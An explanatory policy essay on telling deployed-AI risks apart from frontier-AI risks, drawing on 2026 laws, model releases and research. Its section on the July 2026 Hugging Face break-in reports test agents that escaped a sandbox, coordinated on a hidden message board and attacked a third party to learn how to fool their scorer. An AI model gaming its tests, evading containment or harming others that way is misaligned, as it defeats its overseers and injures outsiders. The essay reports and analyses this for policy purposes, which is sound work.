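# Separating the Risks of Deployed AI from the Risks of Frontier AI in Policy Debate

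## What deployed AI, frontier AI and superintelligence mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people would normally need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, scoring a loan application or writing a program. These systems have little else in common. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the press describes all of these bills as "AI legislation", though some concern faked images, some biased decision systems and some AI that slips out of human control.

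One proposal separates the risks of deployed AI from those of frontier AI. Deployed AI means a system that the public, a profession, a company or a government already uses. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them.

### From narrow systems to superintelligence

A narrow system does one job, such as sorting X-rays into normal and suspicious or calculating credit scores from payment records. American judges have for years consulted COMPAS, a program that produces a "risk assessment" of a defendant for use in sentencing. Curl and Rozenshtein recount that by 2023 police in the United States had run nearly a million face searches through Clearview AI, a company that built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web. COMPAS and Clearview's software are both narrow because they cannot do unrelated tasks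 such as drafting a letter. "Narrow" refers only to the range of tasks, and the stakes can still be as high as a prison term.

A model, the core of a modern AI system, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer has adjusted until together they turn inputs into useful outputs. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, and companies can build it into many products. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists tasks involving customer records, scientific data and website testing.

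The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, use tools and interact with its surroundings with relatively little human intervention. Most current agents are general-purpose models running inside extra software. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button, and the software performs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. OpenAI's Codex, which writes and tests computer code, works this way. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

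Frontier AI is harder to define because the frontier moves. The World Internet Conference defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or training compute. Some laws do apply above a compute threshold, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Conference's definition is also wider than usual, covering leading models in specialised fields and the agents and robots that companies build on them. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a comparison by a firm that tests models, shows how fast the frontier moves. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of two models that OpenAI released in mid-November, matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had been OpenAI's best public model less than eleven weeks earlier.

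Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The best-known one, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives OpenAI's former definition differently, as a system that can do all economically valuable work as well as humans or better. "All" is a much higher bar than "most", and "as well as" is a lower one than "outperform", so a system could meet one version and fail the other. Astra is the leading candidate for an existing AGI, but whether it qualifies is disputed.

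Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. A program that beats every human at chess, or at one branch of mathematics, does not qualify because its superiority is limited to one field. This term, too, has no settled definition. Legal drafts define it differently, and since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" for everything the law calls artificial intelligence, including credit scores.

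### The four steps in a model's life

A model goes through training, internal use and testing, release, and use in products. Harm can occur at more than one of these steps, and a law that covers one may not cover another. GPT-6 Astra has gone through all of them in about the past year, with more public detail than usual.

In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Further rounds reward the behaviour the developer wants, including staying within what users intend, which researchers call alignment. Astra's training was OpenAI's largest "by far", according to a company vice president quoted by Forlini, and its first to use more than 100,000 graphics processors at its Stargate site in Texas. Axios reported that it was also the first in which other AI models played a significant part in supervising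 the work.

Next, staff test what the model can do and begin to use it internally, though in practice this stage overlaps with training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In a separate test on recent flaws, it found and used two that nobody had known about. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties precautions to measured capability. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

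Laboratories also use models in their own research. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), an article by OpenAI's finance chief, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. That figure covers all the agents in use there, including those running on released models, but OpenAI also refers to "internal deployments" and monitors them for unauthorised behaviour. Such monitoring is warranted because in July 2026 models that OpenAI was still testing escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The harm to Hugging Face came from a test, not from a customer's use of a product.

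OpenAI submitted Astra to the United States government for voluntary review before release. The details of that review are not public, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to explain the process when reporters pressed him for specifics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, adds that the American review explicitly carries no power of prior clearance and that Europe has no check before release.

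A model can be released in stages. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on the first day, with paying ChatGPT users and developers who connect their own software to the model to follow in the coming days. The version for general customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, while OpenAI reserves the strongest cyber capabilities for selected partners. Two customers using the same model can therefore have access to very different capabilities. Some AI developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), after which they cannot recall the copies or enforce restrictions on them.

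Training involves only the developer, but the last step, use in products, brings in other companies. Cognition integrated Astra into Devin, its software-engineering agent, on launch day, and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, tried Astra on complex legal work. The company that trained the model, the company that built the product and the person who relies on the output are then separate parties, and Curl and Rozenshtein treat each as a distinct target for legislation. If a lawyer files a brief with a false citation, any of them might be at fault.

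### The state of AI in December 2026

The leading public models come from three American companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, ranks first of 74 models in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, with a score of 65 on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second when Artificial Analysis tested it in mid-November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The order depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, although they judged it bad at software engineering. The exact ranking matters less for policy than the fact that the frontier is a small group of models whose order can change within a month.

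These models are widely used. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, and Friar had reported 2.5 million business customers earlier that month. Some of the uses are medical. According to Friar's article, AI-assisted research helped specialists at Boston Children's Hospital reach more than 40 diagnoses in previously unresolved rare-disease cases.

The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Five days after Astra came out, Friar wrote that one of OpenAI's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. Outsiders learn of such models when a company announces a result or when something goes wrong, as it did in July.

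"Deployed" describes whether people are using a system, and "frontier" describes how capable it is relative to others. An old credit-scoring program is deployed but nowhere near the frontier, while an unreleased model under test may be at the frontier with no users outside its laboratory. The best public models are both deployed and frontier, as Astra was in September. The Astra that fills in an online form for a ChatGPT subscriber is the same model that met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, with refusals and monitoring added. Any rule that assigns each system to only one category has to deal with this overlap.

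### Whether general intelligence has arrived

Brockman ended a briefing for reporters on the day of Astra's release by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." Headlines repeated the line, but Brockman's other remarks were more guarded. Brockman said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun, and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. The technology newsletter Spyglass reported that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". It also reported that when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, as it had been in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

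OpenAI presents Astra as the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world but does not claim that it is AGI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also distinguishes between the personal view of OpenAI's president, Brockman, that "we're there" and the absence of any official declaration. Days earlier, according to *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*, from the news aggregator Ainauten, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

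The test results can support either side. ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning in situations a model has not met before. Astra scored 99.9% on it with a set of supporting tools that OpenAI supplied and 66% with the standard set, while OpenAI's previous best model scored 7.8%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. These results are strong evidence of general reasoning. But the charter's definition is about paid work, and Astra's scores there are lower. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional tasks, and 59.3% on a computer-use test called Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI's tables include no human score for either test, so they don't show whether Astra outperforms people at such work. Much economically valuable work is also physical, which none of these tests measures. Under the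 charter's wording, the claim is neither proven nor disproven, so a law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would have no clear starting date.

### Two groups and a proposal

People who work on AI policy divide roughly into those who put present harms first and those who put loss of control and catastrophe first. The first group points to biased risk scores, police surveillance and faked intimate images, which already have identifiable victims. The second worries about models that evade human supervision or give a small group the means to do vast damage, and believes some of these outcomes would be irreversible. Many people take both worries seriously and disagree mainly about where to direct attention and legal force. The World Internet Conference, for instance, recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. Where the consequences may be hard to reverse, it recommends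 tests before deployment, preset capability thresholds and means of shutdown. The proposal to govern deployed and frontier AI separately distinguishes them more sharply. It would leave deployed systems to existing channels, meaning the professional licensing, product approval, sector regulators and general law that applied before any AI statute. For frontier capabilities, it would consider hard legal limits, meaning rules that forbid building or running a system at all.

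## What separates a near-term risk from a frontier risk

Writers on AI have often divided its dangers into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Near-term lists usually include data privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. Long-term lists centre on superintelligence and on what very advanced AI might do to international security. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that researchers' use of these labels mixes several scales, of which time is only one. For example, one guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. Under those definitions, harm that today's software will cause in thirty years belongs to neither group, while cyberattacks belong to both because they are a problem now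 and will get worse as models improve.

### Four dimensions and a fifth

Prunkl and Whittlestone propose four dimensions for researchers deciding what to study, but these can also be used to describe a risk. The dimensions are capabilities (how advanced the AI system is), impacts (when the effects on society arrive), certainty (how well people understand the problem), and extremity (how large the harm could be).

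People easily confuse capabilities with impacts because both concern time, but an old technology can have long-term effects. If present-day data collection changes what people expect to keep private, the change may outlast the software that caused it. Certainty and extremity are closer to reasons for choosing what to study. Some researchers study biased algorithms because the evidence of harm is good, and others study superintelligence because the harm could be enormous. The largest dangers tend to be the least documented, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be the main cause of the divide between the two groups.

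All four dimensions are matters of degree, and the paper gives two reasons for not reducing them to two camps. The first is that the labels lose information. Three people might all put present harms first for different reasons. One thinks people alive today have the strongest claim to help, another thinks advanced AI is remote or impossible to predict, and a third thinks today's problems are as serious as any to come. Rapid progress in AI ought to change the second person's mind, but it need not change the others'. The second reason is that the labels obscure whatever lies between them. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* argues for studying effects five to fifteen years ahead. It appeals to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is young and hard to change once they are clear. On this argument, effects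 five to fifteen years away are near enough to forecast from current trends and far enough away to influence.

The other reason is that people who think in camps misread each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the best-known case that superintelligence threatens humanity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that it was no threat, citing a survey of experts who did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who shared Bostrom's concern, replied that the case did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at the time, which the survey did not address.

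These objections matter less in law than in research, because laws often set thresholds on continuous scales. People age gradually, for example, but gain the right to vote on a particular birthday. A legislator could accept everything in the paper and still need a threshold, but would have to say which scale it is on.

The table below adds a scale that is not in Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme, namely whether the system is deployed. Capability indicates what a system can do but not who is exposed to it. Deployment also comes in degrees. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, would go at first to a small number of approved customers.

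| Case | How advanced is the system? | When does the harm come? | How certain is it? | How extreme is it? | Is the system deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring filter that discriminates | Ordinary, often narrow | Now, with effects that can last for years | High for the type of harm, lower for any one applicant | Serious for individuals, large in total if many employers use it | Yes |
| A companion chatbot and a vulnerable teenager | General-purpose, not necessarily frontier | Now | Moderate, because causes are hard to separate | Up to the loss of a life | Yes |
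| A public frontier model able to find software flaws | Frontier | Now and over the next few years | High for the ability, low for the damage | Potentially very large | Yes, with some functions held back |
| The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face | Frontier, mostly an internal model | Already past | High | Limited, as far as the victim has disclosed | No, under test |
| Slow damage to institutions from many systems | Mixed, mostly ordinary | Over years or decades | Low | From moderate to existential | Yes |

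### The hiring filter and the companion chatbot

A program that ranks job applications can learn to mark down women or older people just from an employer's past decisions. This requires no advanced technology, and Prunkl and Whittlestone give algorithmic bias as an example of a typical near-term issue. Its impact is harder to classify. They ask whether injustice from current systems could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality". *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* goes further, warning that bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality. Neither work traces the steps by which this would happen, and "long-lasting" might mean twenty years or several centuries. Effects lasting twenty years are easy to believe, since someone the program rejects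 at 22 may earn less for decades. Effects lasting centuries would need an argument that neither work supplies. In the meantime, an employer can audit the program, change it or switch it off.

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as a friend or partner. Suppose a lonely 15-year-old spends hours a day with one, and it encourages self-harm when the teenager mentions it. The danger comes far more from the user's age and state of mind and the product's design than from how capable the model is, and an older model could do the same harm. It is harder to establish that the chatbot caused the harm than it is to establish bias in the hiring case. An auditor can run thousands of invented applications through a hiring filter and count the rejections, but nobody can observe how the same teenager would have fared without the chatbot.

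Near-term risks can also come from frontier models, because companies offer the same models to young people and to security researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety testing of one model, has sections on users under 18, mental health conversations, use inside OpenAI and dangerous capabilities. The case for treating the risk to teenagers as a deployed-AI risk therefore depends on where the harm arises rather than on the model being weak. The harm arises in a product with known users, and changing that product can protect them.

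### The public model that finds software flaws

Astra is both a deployed model and a frontier model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had reached the "Critical" level. Astra launched two days later, so a finding of dangerous capability did not keep it from the public.

OpenAI has tested the model's cyber ability, but the damage it could cause is a forecast that depends on who gets access, how well the model's refusals hold up and how quickly software makers fix the flaws. The same ability is useful for defence. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained both to find exploitable weaknesses and to develop fixes for them, while staying within the scope that researchers set. A risk assessment needs to consider both capability and use, because capability alone does not determine whether a given use is harmful, and a rule that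 looked only at use would overlook what a thief or a hostile government could do with the same model.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Under any scheme, a risk is hard to place as near-term or frontier when the harm has already happened but the system had no users. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Many of them escaped and broke into Hugging Face. At OpenAI's invitation, three researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then spent six days at the company without payment from it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. These agents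 sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

The attack began with a mundane mistake in ExploitGym. Some of its tasks had no solution, and the agents given those tasks began looking for other ways to pass. The Decoder first reported, citing OpenAI, that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could already produce an acceptable answer to any task. The agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. Judging by the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer functioned so that they could fool it.

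Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives the victim's account of the damage. The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement, but it had not yet established whether the intruders had reached customers' data. It also did not know whose agents had broken in. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff ran an open-weight model on the company's own computers.

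OpenAI did not know either. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. An internal alarm went off two days later, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. The leading model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now available to the public. Because these were internal tests, the models did not have the same safeguards as OpenAI's public products.

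This is a near-term harm because it has already happened. But it is also the kind of event that lists of long-term risks were about, since capable agents left their enclosure and acted against a third party. The distinction between deployed and frontier AI classifies the incident better, because it falls plainly on the frontier side. The incident also shows that "frontier" cannot mean "hypothetical", and that a rule whose duties begin at release would have taken effect too late.

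The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. Greenblatt notes that they did not examine how far the security breach extended or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so their numbers describe the agents' behaviour and not the total damage. Their work also does not establish what the incident proves about human control of such systems. The incident does not appear to be isolated, however. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, though it doesn't indicate how serious they were.

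### Slow damage and the accumulative hypothesis

In the last case, faked videos, automated surveillance, manipulative recommendations and lost jobs might each do limited damage but together weaken the institutions that help a society absorb shocks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops this worry into a theory. An existential risk is one that could end in human extinction or in a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. Under what the paper calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The paper compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a significant total.

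On the decisive path, a single system causes the harm. It reaches nearly every part of the economy and infrastructure and meets no resistance as it gains resources. On the accumulative path, many separate systems each disrupt a few institutions. These disruptions interact and amplify one another, and each shock leaves less capacity to absorb the next.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has damaged trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power grids on three continents. A society with working institutions might have got through the blackout, but in this scenario markets crash, countries are too distrustful and too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger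 wars.

This is a thought experiment with no probability attached, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test it. The paper also answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 turned from a regional health crisis into a global economic one. The pandemic shows that damage can spread quickly, but most economies recovered from it, and the hypothesis requires a collapse with no recovery. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and that a model which leaves it out, such as the story of one runaway machine, misses important dangers. That is fair, but the monitoring Kasirzadeh wants would need thresholds for "too much"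 accumulated damage, and the paper leaves others to set them.

If the accumulative hypothesis is at least partly right, we can't separate deployed systems from frontier systems by saying that the former cause small harms and the latter cause large ones. Kasirzadeh calls the strict division between social and existential risks "epistemically unsound" for this reason. Yet the paper still recommends two kinds of oversight. For decisive risks, it proposes central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, it proposes a network of bodies that each monitor a sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

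That is close to governing frontier and deployed AI separately, so the hypothesis refines the proposal more than it defeats it. The refinement is substantial because it makes someone responsible for adding up the harms across sectors. Otherwise, a labour regulator might see only the lost jobs and an election authority only the faked videos, with each harm within tolerable limits.

The 2040 scenario also depends on frontier capabilities more than its moral suggests. Disabling grids on three continents requires very strong cyber capability, and the scenario also includes small laboratories using AI to design deadlier pathogens. Limiting such capabilities might remove the trigger, but no rule on frontier models would repair the fragility that makes the trigger fatal.

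### Which dimensions a lawmaker needs

Timing is the weakest guide to these cases. Sorting by date groups the July break-in with the discriminating hiring filter because both kinds of harm have already occurred, although the break-in is a matter for the control of experiments inside a laboratory and the filter is a matter for employment law. Slow damage is hard to place by date, since it comes from systems in use today but may take decades to show. Judgments about which risks are distant also become outdated. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Eleven years later, OpenAI was selling a model that it rated capable of attacking well-protected systems.

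Certainty is a poor boundary for a similar reason. It affects how much a legislature should be willing to spend or forbid based on a forecast, but one incident can change it overnight. In June 2026, a mass break-in by AI agents being tested would still have been considered a speculative risk.

Capability is a more useful criterion because testers can measure it, imperfectly, before anyone is harmed. Under it, Astra and the July prototype warrant attention whatever their makers intend to do with them. But capability alone would exclude the hiring filter and rank the teenager's chatbot by the strength of its model, which has little to do with the danger.

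Once a system is deployed, it is easier to identify who is exposed and who can step in. The teenager has parents and perhaps a doctor, and a regulator can order the company behind the app to change it. Before release, often nobody outside the developer can see what a system is doing. In July, even the developer did not see what its system was doing for about a week, and the party that was harmed had no part in the test.

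Reversibility is easy to miss because it falls under extremity instead of having its own column among the five. Kasirzadeh observes that people usually separate social from existential risks by how far the harm reaches and whether anyone can recover from it. The two don't always go together. A teenager's death is permanent but confined to one family, while a password theft may affect millions of people who can all change their passwords. For a legislator, the useful test is whether the first case of harm leaves time to prevent the second. Withdrawing a chatbot after a death protects later users, even though it cannot undo the death. But if a developer publishes the weights of a model that can disable power grids, thousands of copies may already be out of reach when the first attack reveals the problem.

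Capability, deployment and reversibility classify four of the cases fairly well. The hiring filter and the chatbot are deployed products whose makers can correct them after a failure. The July prototype needed control before deployment because of what it could do, even though most of the known damage proved repairable. Astra needs attention on both counts. Slow damage is harder to classify because it comes from deployed systems of modest capability and may still be impossible to undo. Neither professional licensing nor a ban on the most capable models addresses that combination.

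## How policy debate runs the two together

People rarely make these distinctions in public debate, because they use one word, AI, for the hiring filter, the companion chatbot and the July prototype. As a result, they usually conflate deployed and frontier AI, and apply a claim that is true of one to the other. Logicians call the underlying error equivocation, in which a key word changes meaning partway through an argument and the conclusion seems to follow only if the change goes unnoticed. In a textbook example, "Feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark", the word "light" refers first to weight and then to colour.

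### The same mistake in two directions

Written out in full, the alarmed version of the argument goes like this:

1. AI could end humanity.
2. The law should tightly restrict anything that could end humanity.
3. The software that reads X-rays at this clinic is AI.
4. So the law should tightly restrict the clinic's software.

In the claim about humanity, "AI" means a possible superintelligence, or at least a very capable model that has escaped control, but in the claim about the clinic it means any software that learns from data. The argument fails under either meaning, because the clinic has no superintelligence and most software that learns from data plainly could not end humanity.

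The sentence "AI could end humanity" makes this confusion easy to miss because it doesn't specify whether all AI could or only some. When people hear that mushrooms can kill, they know that this is true of only a few species, so they don't conclude that supermarkets should stop selling mushrooms. Many voters and legislators don't know enough about AI to make the same distinction.

The dismissive version reverses the direction:

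1. AI makes silly mistakes.
2. Anything that makes silly mistakes is too stupid to be dangerous.
3. Advanced AI is AI.
4. So advanced AI is no danger.

This argument uses mistakes made by particular chatbots to draw a conclusion about much more capable systems, some of which don't exist yet. It would be weak even if "AI" meant the same thing throughout, because a system can be bad at one task and very good at another. For example, the agents in OpenAI's July test misunderstood their scorer and still broke into Hugging Face.

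Speakers rarely state either argument in full. They usually give the opening claim and the conclusion, and the audience fills in the rest. Replacing "AI" each time with the name of the system in question can expose the missing steps. "A future superintelligence could end humanity, so we should restrict this X-ray reader" doesn't explain how the X-ray reader contributes to the risk. Sometimes there is a real connection between a clinic and frontier risk, such as when the clinic also runs a chatbot on a frontier model and patients can talk it out of its safeguards. The speaker then has to argue for that connection instead of relying on the word "AI" to imply it.

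### One name for everything

The White House's executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, is a recent case of conflation by naming. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, traces the name to a speech at the United Nations a week earlier, in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

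Before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the winning phrase was already "an existing term of art". The order's stated reasons rely on that older meaning. In the passage that Giella (2026) reproduces in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the White House praises "today's frontier systems" and presents their growing abilities as the start of a new era. Although these reasons concern only a handful of models, the order defines Super Intelligence as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code.

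The legal definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, according to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" to pursue objectives set by people. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, a copy of the statute on a legal reference site, adds that such systems use input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options.

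An ordinary credit score fits this description fairly easily. The lender sets the objective, which is to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. A computer analyses the records of past borrowers to work out how much weight to give a missed payment or a large debt, then applies those weights to the applicant's record to produce a numerical prediction. That prediction influences a real environment because the bank uses it to grant or refuse the loan. A points table that a committee drew up by hand would probably fall outside the definition, since no automated analysis produced it. A lawyer might object that reading a payment file is not "perceiving" anything. Unless that objection succeeds, a computer-fitted credit score counts under the statute as artificial intelligence, which the executive branch now calls Super Intelligence.

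The broad definition is older than the new name. Trump's January 2025 order on AI (Federal Register, 2025) borrowed the same definition. A broad definition does little harm in a law that organises research, where legislators want to include old methods as well as new ones. It causes confusion when attached to a name that most people already used to mean something cleverer than any human.

So far the legal effect is small. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are, and Wiley Rein stresses that the order changes the terminology, not the range of technologies federal law covers. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects the difficulty to be practical, because organisations will read "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in state laws and their own contracts, and will have to work out when the two refer to the same systems.

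The effect on public argument could be larger. Giella reports that the White House has launched a competition for children to explore "super intelligence". A parent who knows the word from a school competition may well think that people who want to ban superintelligence mean classroom software. Trump has also moved between the two meanings. On 4 December, after praising the technology as "super", he added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that some care was needed. The remark makes sense for frontier models but not for credit scoring. Even specialists read the name narrowly at first. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, described the United Nations speech as a proposal to rename frontier AI, but the order that appeared the next day covered all AI.

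California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on 30 September by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", whatever term the federal government adopts. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes this as "declaring the obvious". But the old name is just as broad. The same announcement puts workplace surveillance, faked images and safety checks on companies that make genetic material under one heading, California's AI framework. The new laws are clearer than the heading because each concerns a particular act, such as an employer dismissing someone based solely on an AI system's output.

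Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, came closer to restoring the distinction. Giella quotes him guaranteeing that from next year Congress will not call AI "SI" unless it is referring to a frontier language model near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". This is one member's prediction about Congress, but Lieu would reserve the term for the systems that gave it its force, whereas Newsom's order only rejects the federal label.

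Federal agencies have mostly complied, with lapses. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, introduces it as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), published by Inside the Suits, a small website that tracks public promises, found that on 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The White House has also applied the new name retroactively, referring in a fact sheet to the previous administration's "SI policies". A reader who takes the phrase in its older sense would think that President Biden had made policy for machines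 that surpass human beings.

A new legal definition could settle the matter. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose one, along with any changes to the existing definition of AI. Inside the Suits puts the deadline at 28 November. No draft appears to have been published by early December, and Giella's article of 6 December still gives the borrowed definition. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since the order requires him to submit a proposal to the president, not to publish it. If the proposal reserves "Super Intelligence" for systems above some level of capability, it will clear up most of the confusion. If it keeps the present scope and Congress agrees, the confusion will be written into law.

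### One remedy for everything

Legislators can also conflate deployed and frontier AI by proposing a single response to every complaint about AI. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders did this on 25 March 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214). The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, where companies train and run models.

The bill opens with findings, in which legislators set out why a law is necessary. They cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and a prediction by Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, that AI-powered surveillance will keep citizens "on their best behavior". They also cite a planned data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity each year as New Orleans, and an estimate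 by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The findings thus group job losses, surveillance, electricity use and extinction together as dangers of a single thing.

The halt applies to any site where someone develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also applies to any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. A site that meets this second test counts as an AI data centre even if it runs no AI, so the halt could cover a large new computing centre for weather forecasting or one that hosts X-ray software for hospitals.

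Yet the halt would leave much frontier development unaffected. Companies could keep using their existing data centres, including the one where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. The agents behind the July break-in also ran on existing machines. Over time, a shortage of new computing power would probably slow the training of larger models, but the bill does not limit what developers may train in the meantime. It is a poor fit for someone worried about loss of control, because it stops hospital computing but lets dangerous experiments continue.

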